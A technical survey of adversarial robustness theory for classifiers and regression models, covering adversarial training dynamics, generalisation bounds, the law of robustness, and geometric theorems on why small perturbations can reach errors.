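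The theorem follows training only up to a stopping time, when the parameter vector exceeds a fixed length or the system leaves the region where the worst-case loss has a well-defined gradient. Sabelli shows that for losses that grow no faster than quadratically, the squared length on the deterministic path grows at most exponentially in t while the path stays in that region. A high enough length limit is therefore never reached before time T. For adversarial least squares, the gradient formula breaks down only if θ = 0 or the ordinary risk is zero. Sabelli proves that the deterministic path reaches neither if the length of θ and the ordinary risk both start positive, so the stopping condition does not restrict the theorem in this case.

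The path for least squares also shows what adversarial training does along the way. It acts like ordinary regression with a ridge penalty, except that the strength of the penalty and the learning rate both change during training. They depend on a single ratio q, the length of θ divided by the square root of the ordinary risk:

penalty = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + ε√(2/π)·q).

When the parameters are short relative to the remaining error, the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, q rises and the penalty weakens.

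If q settles down, as it does in Sabelli's numerical solutions, a fixed-point equation gives the final risk. For uncorrelated inputs, noiseless targets with ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 1, the equation has the solution q = 1, and the adversarial risk on the deterministic path ends at

0.90 / (1 − γ/2).

Here, 0.90 is the lowest adversarial risk any linear model can reach. With γ = 0.1 training ends at 0.95, and with γ = 0.5 it ends at 1.20, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. In ordinary noiseless regression, a constant learning rate below 2 would bring the risk to zero. Under attack, the examples still have a positive worst-case loss at the best parameters, so the random steps never shrink to zero. Sabelli proves that, as a result, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best parameters.

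A rate this good is possible partly because the setting is easier. Every example is new, so the model has no training set to overfit, and the theorem does not apply to the robust generalisation gap. The inputs come from at most two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices commute. The theorem does not cover random features, hidden layers, or attacks that are bounded per coordinate.

When training reuses data, the parameters depend on examples that will be used again. For training without an attacker, earlier work has derived deterministic paths for gradient descent that passes over the same data many times. Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, handle a related difficulty in a search problem, where their algorithm solves a series of linear programs with the same random matrix. They prove that the matrix stays close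 to Gaussian after conditioning on the earlier solutions, so the CGMT applies in every round. Their main theorems give limits without rates, and nobody appears to have adapted the method to adversarial training.

### Lower bounds and central limit theorems

There appears to be no published central limit theorem or matching lower bound for the adversarial risk of an adversarially trained random features model. The closest results either keep the input dimension fixed as the sample size grows or concern a different quantity.

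Several of these results describe the trained parameters. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) derives the minimax rate for robust linear regression, the best rate that any estimator can guarantee in the worst case. It also proposes a two-stage estimator that converges at a sharp rate when the dimension is low or the true parameters are sparse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives limiting distributions for attacks that are limited in each coordinate. In linear regression, it studies a two-step version of adversarial training in which the perturbation budget used in training shrinks faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n. The limiting variance is then proportional to the number of nonzero true parameters, rather than to the full dimension d as in ordinary least squares.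 With 5 relevant inputs out of 100, this reduces the variance twentyfold.

A limiting distribution for the parameters does not directly give one for the risk. When the dimension d is fixed and the training budget equals the test budget, the trained parameters approach the minimiser of the adversarial risk, where the gradient of the risk is zero. A parameter error of order 1/√n therefore raises the risk by only order 1/n. In the proportional regime, where d grows in proportion to n, there are d such contributions, so their total does not vanish. Its fluctuations are of order √d/n, or equivalently 1/√d.

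Kim and Kwon prove central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach on the sample. To do so, they had to replace the attacker's hard budget with a cost that grows smoothly with the distance moved, because under a hard budget an arbitrarily small change in the data can make this risk jump. In their example, three classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each point by a total of 1, summed over the coordinates. The attacker can bring all three classes to the origin, where any classifier must guess and is wrong two times in three. If the third point starts even slightly further out, the attacker can no longer make it meet either of the other two, and the lowest possible risk drops from two thirds to one third.

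One of their theorems shows that √n times the gap between the sample's risk and its expected value becomes Gaussian as n grows. This describes the spread of the sample's risk but not how far its expected value is from the population's risk. Another theorem uses the population's risk in place of the expected value, but it requires adding random noise to the inputs first. Both theorems require a certain dual optimisation problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove this uniqueness for two classes under further conditions.

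They also bound the excess risk of the classifier that is optimal for the sample, compared with the best possible one. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound on the expected excess risk is of order n^(−1/d). At d = 100 and n = 1,000,000 this is 0.87 before constants, so a million examples barely reduce it. The bound on fluctuations above the mean is much stronger than this bound on the mean itself. For inputs in a region of diameter D, the excess risk is more than t above its mean with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2D²)). For the same n, with D = 10 and t = 0.05, this probability is at most about 4 in a million.

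## Bounds on robust generalisation that hold for whole classes of models

The exact limits in the earlier sections each describe one training method on one kind of data. A cruder but more general approach bounds the robust generalisation gap for every model in a class at once. Such a bound holds however the model is chosen, and often for any data distribution. It also holds at every sample size, so it needs no rate of convergence, but it has to allow for the worst model in the class.

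### Rademacher complexity

Give each training example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) a random sign bᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class H of functions is

Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ max over h in H of Σ bᵢ·h(zᵢ) ].

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random signs. A single function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity ½, because some member is 1 exactly where the signs are positive.

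To bound the gap, take H to be the worst-case losses of all the models in the class. If these losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α every model in the class satisfies

Gap(θ) ≤ 2·Rad(H) + 3·√(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples and α = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the complexity decides whether the bound is useful. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett point out that the bound is tight in one sense, since the largest gap in the class is at least on the order of the complexity. The trained model may have a much smaller gap.

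### Where dimension enters for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with labels ±1, the margin on an example is y·θᵀx, which is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to ε lowers every margin by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Consider the class of all θ whose ℓₐ norm, (Σ|θⱼ|ᵃ)^(1/a), is at most W. Yin and colleagues prove that the attack adds at most

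ε·W·d^(1 − 1/a) / √n

to the complexity of the margins, and that the total is at least a constant times this amount.

The extra term arises because the reduction ε‖θ‖₁ is the same for every example. In the definition of complexity it therefore multiplies the sum of the signs, which is typically about √n in size. When that sum is negative, the term is largest for a θ with the largest possible ‖θ‖₁. Under a Euclidean constraint (a = 2), the largest value of ‖θ‖₁ is W√d, which a vector with equal coordinates reaches. If the constraint is on ‖θ‖₁ itself, the largest value is W, which does not depend on the dimension.

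*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to attacks in any ℓᵣ norm. The dimension then contributes a factor of d^(1 − 1/r − 1/a), or no factor if the exponent is zero or negative. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR10 image and a Euclidean constraint on θ, the factor is 55 for per-coordinate attacks and 1 for Euclidean ones. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the complexity of linear classes under attack differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2.

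Much of the dimension factor comes from how the attack is measured. If each input coordinate has size about 1, inputs have length √d, and the ordinary complexity of the Euclidean class is already about W√(d/n). A per-coordinate attack with ε = 0.1 raises this complexity by at most 5%. The attack term dominates only when inputs are short compared with ε√d, the Euclidean length of the attack.

In favourable cases, these bounds are small enough to be useful. Suppose inputs and θ have length at most 1, the attack can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05, and the loss falls from 1 to 0 as the margin under attack rises from 0 to 0.1. With 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.11 with 95% probability.

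### A rate that does not vanish in the proportional regime

Bounds for the error rate itself need no constraint on θ. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the error rate under attack, measured on n samples with p features, is within order √(p/n) of its true value for all linear classifiers at once. For each label, the inputs that a linear classifier gets wrong form a half-space, and the attack shifts that half-space by the attacker's reach. The attack therefore doesn't make the class richer, so the usual argument for half-spaces applies.

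This argument does not extend far beyond linear models. Enlarging every decision region by ε can turn a class with finite VC dimension, the usual criterion for learnability, into one with infinite VC dimension. Dobriban and colleagues handle one nonlinear case, in which the inputs are single numbers and each predicted class is a union of at most 2k intervals, and obtain a rate of k/√n.

In the proportional regime, √(p/n) does not shrink as n grows. At p/n = 1/3, it stays at 0.58. The guarantee as stated by Dobriban and colleagues is vacuous for any deviation below √(p/n), whatever the value of its unspecified constant. Reducing √(p/n) to 0.05 requires 400 samples per feature.

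They give no matching lower bound, but a classical counting argument shows that a bound covering every distribution cannot shrink to zero while the ratio of samples to dimensions stays fixed. If labels are coin flips and n = 2p, some linear classifier fits the whole training set about half the time, although its error on new data is 50%. The same holds under attack if the inputs have large enough norm to make the attack negligible. The exact theory also predicts a persistent gap. In the Gaussian regression example with two samples per dimension, the limit for adversarial training was 0.96. A class-wide bound should therefore not vanish there, but it cannot be used to distinguish a good training method from a bad one.

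### How many more samples robustness needs

The √(p/n) rate is the same with and without an attacker, but on particular distributions robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), whose CIFAR10 result appears in the first section, proves this for two spherical Gaussian classes in d dimensions. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, ordinary accuracy needs only a constant number of samples, while accuracy under per-coordinate attacks needs order √d samples.

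For example, let the class means be θ and −θ, where θ has d = 10,000 coordinates, all equal to 1, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation 5. The learner estimates θ by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the sample, and the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5. A linear classifier that used the true means would be almost perfect even under attack.

With one training example, each coordinate of θ is 1 plus noise five times as large. On clean inputs, the noise mostly cancels in the sum over 10,000 coordinates, and accuracy is above 99.99%. An attacker can shift that sum by 0.5·‖θ‖₁, which adds up the coordinates' absolute values, so the noise does not cancel and accuracy falls below 0.01%. Accuracy under attack rises to about 29% with four examples and to over 99% with ten.

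The theorem allows the noise to grow as d^(1/4), so the ordinary problem stays equally easy as d increases. Robustness requires the noise in each coordinate of θ to stay below a fixed level, so the sample must grow with the variance of the noise, which is proportional to √d. In the example, 16 times as many dimensions would require 40 training examples instead of ten. The paper's lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and matches this √d growth up to a logarithmic factor.

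### Bounds for deep networks

For networks with several layers, the worst-case loss no longer has a closed form, and the known bounds are much looser. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under per-coordinate attacks is at least of order ρ·ε·√(d/n), where ρ limits the product of the layers' spectral norms (their largest stretching factors). For training without an attacker, earlier upper bounds depend only logarithmically on the dimension for fixed norms of the weights and inputs.

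Upper bounds for attacked networks have tended to grow with the depth and width of the network and the diameter of the data. Chu (2026, *Concave Certificates*) argues that this growth is an artefact, because a network's Lipschitz constant already limits the harm an attack can do. Chu defines growth functions, which give how much the loss can rise when an input moves by a distance t, and uses their complexity to bound the added complexity of the adversarial losses. The resulting bound does not depend separately on depth, width or data diameter.

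This is compatible with the √d in the lower bound. If a network's output changes by at most ρ per unit of Euclidean distance, it can change by up to ρ√d when every coordinate moves by 1, so the sensitivity of the loss can introduce a dependence on dimension. Chu's result is an upper bound on the added complexity, with no matching lower bound. A related bound in the same paper replaces the usual 1/√n with a term of order n^(−1/d), which hardly shrinks as n grows when d is large.

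PAC-Bayesian bounds take a different route. They start from a probability distribution over weights that does not depend on the data, the prior, and charge the trained network for how far a distribution centred on its weights has moved from it. The centred distribution adds random noise to the weights, and the noise may be only as large as the network can tolerate without changing its predictions much. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set out the development of these bounds. An early version for attacked networks, by Farnia and colleagues, multiplied the ordinary complexity term by a factor that could be enormous. With five layers of spectral norm 2, it is 1 + 1,984·ε/κ, where κ is the smallest length of the loss gradient. Xiao and colleagues removed this factor. For a network with k layers of h units, their bound on the error under attack is the share of training examples with a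 worst-case margin below γ, plus a term of order

√( (B + ε)²·k²·h·ln(kh)·Φ / (γ²·n) ).

Here B is an upper limit on the length of the inputs, and Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms times a sum over layers that is at least k. The attack now changes the bound only by replacing B with B + ε.

The bound is still vacuous for networks of ordinary size. In a network without biases, no margin can exceed √2·B times the product of the spectral norms. So if any training example has a margin above γ, the term is at least √(k³·h·ln(kh)/(2n)), whatever the weights. With five layers of 1,000 units, 50,000 examples and the unspecified constant set to 1, this is about 3.3, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Jin and colleagues drop the assumption that the random weights are independent, so their bound includes the correlations between weights. They use the bound to guide training, by penalising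 those correlations, which does not require it to be below 1. None of these PAC-Bayesian bounds has a matching lower bound.

### Stability of the training algorithm

Stability bounds depend on the training algorithm as well as the model class. They are based on how far the trained parameters move when one training example changes. If the parameters barely move, the model cannot have adapted much to any single example, so its generalisation gap is small.

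For gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, a small enough step never moves two parameter vectors further apart, except where the two runs use different examples. Under attack this fails. The worst perturbation can jump when the parameters change slightly, so each step can push the two vectors apart by up to 2μCε, where μ is the step size and C measures how strongly the gradient depends on the input. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, add up these effects over T steps. Their result covers a network of computers that each hold part of the data. For n examples in total, the expected gap is at most

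2·A·μT·(C·ε + A/n),

where A is the largest slope of the loss in the parameters.

More data shrinks only the second term. With A = C = 1, ε = 0.1 and μT = 100, the bound is above 20 for any amount of data. With ε = 0.01 and μT = 1, it is about 0.02 for a large sample. That bound is informative, but a model with μT = 1 has hardly trained.

Hosseini and colleagues prove no lower bound, and for logistic regression the first term cannot be tight for large samples. If inputs have length 1, a run with μT = 100 and ε = 0.1 produces parameters of length at most 110. The Rademacher bound for linear classes then limits the expected gap to about 0.23 with a million examples, and this limit falls as the sample grows. The stability bound is more useful for choosing when to stop training. The optimisation error falls as 1/(μT), so the sum of the two errors is smallest at an intermediate training time.

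### The law of robustness

A model that fits noisy training data closely can have steep slopes as a result. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness (2021), which More and colleagues take as their starting point, relates those slopes to the number of parameters. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions and are scaled to length about 1. If a model with N parameters fits n noisy labels with error below the noise level, which is the true function's error, its Lipschitz constant Λ must be at least of order √(nd/N), up to logarithms. A smooth fit, with Λ of order 1, therefore needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR10 that is about 150 million, although 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels.

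The proof uses concentration of measure. If the inputs have this property, the outputs of any fixed function with Lipschitz constant Λ cluster around their mean, and the chance that the outputs follow n independent noisy labels is about exp(−c·nd/Λ²) for some constant c. A class with N parameters contains roughly e^N distinguishable functions, so one of them can follow the noise only if N is at least of order nd/Λ².

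A simple construction shows that nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. In high dimensions, random inputs of length 1 are about √2 apart, so cones of radius ½ centred on them don't overlap. A function made of one such cone of height yᵢ for each training input, and zero elsewhere, fits every label with about nd parameters. Its slope is at most 2 for labels between −1 and 1. It also predicts zero on almost every new input, so a smooth, perfect fit does not guarantee that a model has learned anything.

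For this reason, the law does not contradict Hassani and Javanmard's prediction that more parameters can raise the adversarial risk. The law gives a condition that every smooth fit must meet, but it does not imply that training a larger model gives a smoother fit, or that a smooth fit has a low risk on new inputs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, add that Hassani and Javanmard's adversarially trained models do not interpolate, whereas the law concerns models that fit the noise.

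The two results also cover different ranges of N. In the proportional regime, N grows like n, so it is far below nd. When inputs have length √d, as in the random features theorem, the law implies that any model that fits the noise has a slope of at least order √(n/N). This minimum falls as the network widens, but the adversarial risk also depends on how well the model predicts.

Other researchers have extended the law to arbitrary distributions on a bounded region, where fitting below the noise level requires Λ of order n^(1/d). This order cannot be improved for a partial fit, since training inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart and bumps of that width are enough. The requirement is trivial for images, because n^(1/d) is 1.004 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

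More and colleagues connect the law to the robust generalisation gap. An attacker can raise the misfit on a training example by at most Λε. If the model fits the data exactly, its worst-case training loss is therefore at most Λ²ε², while its adversarial risk is at least the noise variance σ². Hence

Gap ≥ σ² − Λ²ε².

With σ = 0.5, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. Nearly all of this is ordinary overfitting, since the same model would have a gap of at least 0.25 without an attacker. The bound is strongest for smooth models only because smoothness keeps the worst-case training loss low.

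More and colleagues then combine the lower bound on the gap with an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. Over the whole class, this gives the known order n^(1/d) for Λ. For models with small losses, the bound depends on ε, and for a fixed ε it stops growing as n increases. They describe this as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant. But the n^(1/d) requirement still applies to these models, because whether a function fits the clean data does not depend on the attacker. The restriction to small losses changes only the strength of the proven bound. The bound also has no direct dependence on the number of parameters, so it does not explain when width helps.

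### When the attacker can reach a noisy training point

Peng and Yang ask how robust the best interpolating method could be. The inputs lie in a cube of fixed dimension d, and the labels are f*(x) plus noise, where f* is an unknown function of smoothness β. The risk is the largest squared difference between the prediction within distance ε of x and the true value f*(x). For methods free to ignore the noise, the best worst-case (minimax) rate is

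ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term arises because f* itself can change over a distance ε. The second is the usual error in estimating f* without an attacker.

Interpolating methods have a third term, the expected largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. An interpolating model must output the noisy label yᵢ at the input xᵢ, so an attacker who can move x to xᵢ makes the prediction wrong by the full amount of the noise. Without an attacker, interpolation need not worsen the minimax rate, because a model can follow f* almost everywhere and confine its errors to extremely thin spikes at the training inputs, which add little to the average error over random inputs.

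Peng and Yang prove upper and lower bounds that match these rates up to constants. For exact interpolation, the extra term is of order n·ε^d when few inputs have a training point within distance ε, and log(n·ε^d) when most inputs have many such points. In two dimensions with n = 10,000, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the best possible risk is of order 0.01, but an interpolating method has risk of order 1. More data makes the interpolating method worse, because the spikes at the training points become denser.

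Stopping slightly short of an exact fit doesn't help. To recover the best rate at every attack strength, a method must be allowed to miss some labels by a multiple of √(log n), the order of the largest of n noise terms.

In one simulation, the true function is x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2, with 80 training points. A local polynomial fit had a median risk of 0.07 without an attack and 0.16 under an attack with ε = 0.05. The risk of an interpolating method that is optimal without an attacker rose from 0.09 to 0.83.

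Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. This is correct in their setting, but the mechanism behind it weakens rapidly as the dimension grows. For inputs spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 coordinates, an attacker would need to change each coordinate by up to about 94% of the cube's width to reach any of 50,000 training points from a typical input. If interpolation harms image classifiers under small attacks, it must do so either through another mechanism or because images occupy a region of much lower dimension.

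### Trained networks of infinite width

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) applies the same ideas to very wide networks trained without attacks. With suitable scaling, the weights of an infinitely wide network barely change during training, which becomes regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The target now belongs to a Sobolev space, which measures smoothness through the average size of derivatives. The minimax rate has the same form as before, with the Sobolev smoothness s in place of β, and the upper and lower bounds again match.

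If s > d/2 and training stops at the right time, the network reaches this optimal rate without adversarial training. The fitted function is still smooth at that point, so a small attack can change its output only slightly. If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function that fits every label with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. Its adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n·ε^d), so the risk diverges if n·ε^d does. This lower bound is for one particular interpolant, and Hou and colleagues give no matching upper bound.

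The network has infinitely many parameters in both cases, so width alone doesn't explain the damage. It depends on whether training continues until the network fits the noise. But the theorems leave a wide range of training times unexplained. In five dimensions with s = 3 and n = 10,000, the optimal stopping time is about 150 in the theorems' units, ignoring constants, while the proof of divergence applies only after about 600 million.

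Hou and colleagues solved the infinite-width dynamics numerically and found that the adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time. In one dimension it rose drastically. On five-dimensional synthetic data and a ten-variable medical data set, it levelled off at a high value instead, as one would expect if the attacker reaches fewer training points in higher dimensions. Their theorems keep d fixed while n grows and leave open the case where both grow together. They also cite earlier work by Fu and Wang showing that very long adversarial training eventually makes such wide networks less robust, so early stopping is still needed.

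## Theorems on the geometry of inputs: when small perturbations must reach an error

Unlike the results so far, another group of theorems makes no assumption about a model's weights, its training method or the class of models it comes from. These theorems concern the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, enlarged by ε in every direction, and the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution falls in this enlarged set. If an attack succeeds whenever the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input, that probability is the adversarial risk under 0-1 loss.

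### The Gaussian case

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let the errors have probability p. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the enlarged set a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The two are equal when the errors fill a half-space, such as all inputs whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold. For p = 1% the threshold is 2.33. Enlarging the half-space by 2.33 moves the threshold to zero, so the enlarged set holds 50% of the probability. At a distance of 4.65 it holds 99%. Only one coordinate matters here, so these distances are the same in every dimension, while the typical length of an input grows as √d. At d = 3,072 that length is about 55. An attacker can therefore reach an error from half of all inputs by moving them 4% of their length, and from 99% of them by moving 8%.

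An error set of any other shape is at least as bad for the defender. For example, if the errors are the longest 1% of inputs, half of all inputs lie within 1.65 of an error and 99% lie within 3.3, because the length of a Gaussian input has a standard deviation of only about 0.71.

Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At one error in a million, half of all inputs can still be within 4.75 of an error, which is only about twice the distance at an error rate of 1%. To keep half of all inputs at least 10% of their length away from any error, a classifier needs an error rate below about 1.5 in 100 million at d = 3,072. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 coordinates, the error rate would have to be below about 10⁻³²⁹.

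The inequality also applies when an attacker wants a specific wrong label. If the classifier gives that label to 0.1% of inputs, the attacker can reach it from 99% of inputs by moving each input a distance of at most 5.42. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that choosing the label makes an attack only slightly harder in high dimensions.

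### From spheres to any concentrated space

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, where the label is the sphere that the input lies on. If a model gets a share p of the inner sphere wrong, they prove that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

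Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√d.

The errors are furthest away when they form a cap, the part of a sphere that a half-space cuts off. At d = 500 and p = 1% the expression is about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures on this task, using training sets of different sizes. At every error rate they could measure, their attack found errors about as far away as a cap of the same probability would be. These networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

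The theorem does not limit the robustness of a classifier that makes no errors. If such a classifier's decision boundary lies halfway between the spheres, it has no adversarial example within 0.15 of any input. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared activations to an error-free solution using 50 million examples. When trained on one million, the same kind of network made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples.

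Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, removed the restriction to spheres. Their theorem uses the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The theorem has two parts:

- If the error rate is above α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
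- If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, at least 1 − γ of them lie within b₁ + b₂.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose the inputs within b₁ of an error have total probability at most one half. The remaining inputs then have probability at least one half, so all but α(b₁) of the probability lies within b₁ of them. The errors have probability greater than α(b₁), so some error lies within b₁ of a remaining input. This is a contradiction, because the remaining inputs are by definition further than b₁ from every error. The second part applies the definition of α to the set of inputs within b₁ of an error, which has probability greater than one half by the first part.

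For Gaussian inputs, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), and the theorem again gives the distance of 4.65. In most other spaces only an upper bound on α is available, so the theorem gives a longer distance. Even for Gaussian inputs, using the common bound ½·exp(−b²/2) would give 5.6.

The theorem covers uniform distributions on cubes and balls, random permutations, and any inputs with independent coordinates if the attacker may replace a limited number of coordinates. With 3,072 independent coordinates and a 1% error rate, replacing 169 coordinates is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. That number does not apply to images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that the law of robustness relies on a similar assumption.

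### Limits that apply to perfect classifiers

Two further theorems hold without assuming that the classifier makes errors. Here an attack succeeds if the prediction on the perturbed input differs from the original label or the original prediction, even if the perturbation changes the correct answer.

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues consider classes on the unit sphere or in the unit cube. For the cube, let U be the highest density of a class, where the uniform distribution has density 1, and suppose that the classifier gives this class at most half of the cube. A random input from the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

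1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The preprint prints 2π in the exponent, but its own isoperimetric inequality gives π.) The bound holds because a safe input must lie more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class. The rest of the cube has at least half the volume, so expanding it by ε leaves very little volume for safe inputs. The probability of drawing a safe input is at most U times that remaining volume. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U = 2, and at least 98.6% of its inputs are unsafe at ε = 1. For comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 23 apart.

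Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function g turns d hidden standard Gaussian variables into an image. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and the classifier predicts no class for more than half of the images, a perturbation of size η can change the prediction with probability at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

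At η = 2L this is 83%. The result is strongest when the number of hidden variables, d, is large, since typical images then have length about √d after rescaling. With L = 1 and d = 100, 2L is still 20% of that length. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human vision, so if people are robust to small perturbations, no smooth model with many hidden variables can describe natural images correctly.

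| Theorem | Inputs | Condition on the classifier | Distance needed, relative to input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | A fixed error rate above zero | Order 1/√d |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | A fixed error rate above zero | Order 1/√d in the standard examples |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of d Gaussian variables | No class predicted for more than half the inputs | Order L/√d |
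| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | At most half the space given to the class | Order 1/√d if the density bound stays fixed |

None of these theorems depends on the training method, architecture or sample size. Adversarial training, a larger network or more data can bring a classifier up to the limit but not past it. They can change the limit only by lowering the error rate, in theorems where the limit depends on it.

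They also prove only that an error exists nearby, and that error may still be hard for an attacker to find. Huang's *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) builds a general framework around the distinction between nearby errors and the attacks that reach them. Huang describes its scope as structural, and it does not change what the limits above imply.

### Localised data

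At ε = 10, the theorem for the cube gives a nontrivial guarantee only if the density bound U is below about 10¹³⁸. A class that uses 90% of each pixel's range can already exceed this limit. If it is spread evenly over a cube of side 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, its density is 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴¹, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove that extra dimensions need not make a task harder. If every pixel of an image becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the Euclidean distance needed to fool every possible classifier and the Euclidean norm of the image both grow by exactly a factor of b. The maximum density rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension.

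Pal and colleagues made localisation the centre of their reply to the impossibility theorems. Their proof that robustness requires it works as follows. Let A be the region where a classifier predicts some class, and S the part of A from which no attack of size ε can escape. A ball of radius ε around any point of S fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds from below the volume of a set enlarged in this way, then gives

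vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · vol(A) ≤ exp(−dε)·vol(A)

when all inputs lie in the unit ball. If the adversarial risk is at most δ, then S holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of at least one class, so that class is localised.

This condition rules out less than it appears to, because Pal and colleagues already assume that all the data stay at least ε away from the edge of the unit ball. Such data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most exp(−dε) times that of the unit ball. At ε = 0.05 and d = 3,072, this fraction is less than 10⁻⁶⁶, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem tightens this bound only by the ratio of vol(A) to the volume of the unit ball, which is a factor of two if two classes share the ball equally.

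Localisation is also not sufficient, because two classes can occupy the same tiny set. Separation between the classes makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose each class has a set holding at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then has adversarial risk at most δ + γ. This classifier predicts each class throughout the ε-neighbourhood of that class's set, after removing the overlaps. The construction needs the sets to be far apart, but does not require them to have small volume. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends the result to any measure of distance, including the number of changed pixels.

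One of their earlier examples puts the first class within 0.1 of the pole of a unit sphere and spreads the second evenly over the rest. The first class is so dense at the pole that U is infinite, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A classifier with its boundary 0.5 from the pole therefore withstands attacks of size 0.4 on nearly every input.

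The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues can still apply to localised data. For example, uniform inputs on a cube of side 0.9 become more localised as d grows, but shrinking a cube only rescales the distances inside it, so the inputs remain just as concentrated relative to the cube's size. A classifier that errs on 1% of the cube is therefore still vulnerable.

Robust classifiers can still exist, as an example with two Gaussian classes shows. Let their means be 20 apart and let each coordinate have variance 1. A boundary halfway between them has an error rate below 10⁻²³, which rises only to about 3 in 10 million under an attack of size 5. But any classifier that errs on 1% of one class has half of that class within 2.33 of an error, so robustness here requires extremely high accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026)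 gives sufficient conditions for a robust classifier to exist for mixtures of Gaussian classes, using ellipsoids around the class means as the separated sets.

Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires an exponential amount of data.

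### Where real classifiers make their errors

The half-space in the Gaussian example keeps typical inputs as far as possible from an error, but there is no particular reason for a learner's errors to fall there. Suppose that inputs are standard Gaussian, a linear rule labels them without noise, and a linear classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The errors fill the thin wedges between the true boundary and the learned one. Both boundaries pass through the centre of the data, so half of all inputs lie within about 0.66 of an error, while the isoperimetric upper bound on this median distance is 2.33. If the error rate drops to one in a million, the bound rises to 4.75, but the median distance stays near 0.67. The bound is loose because it doesn't take into account the labels, which determine where the errors are.

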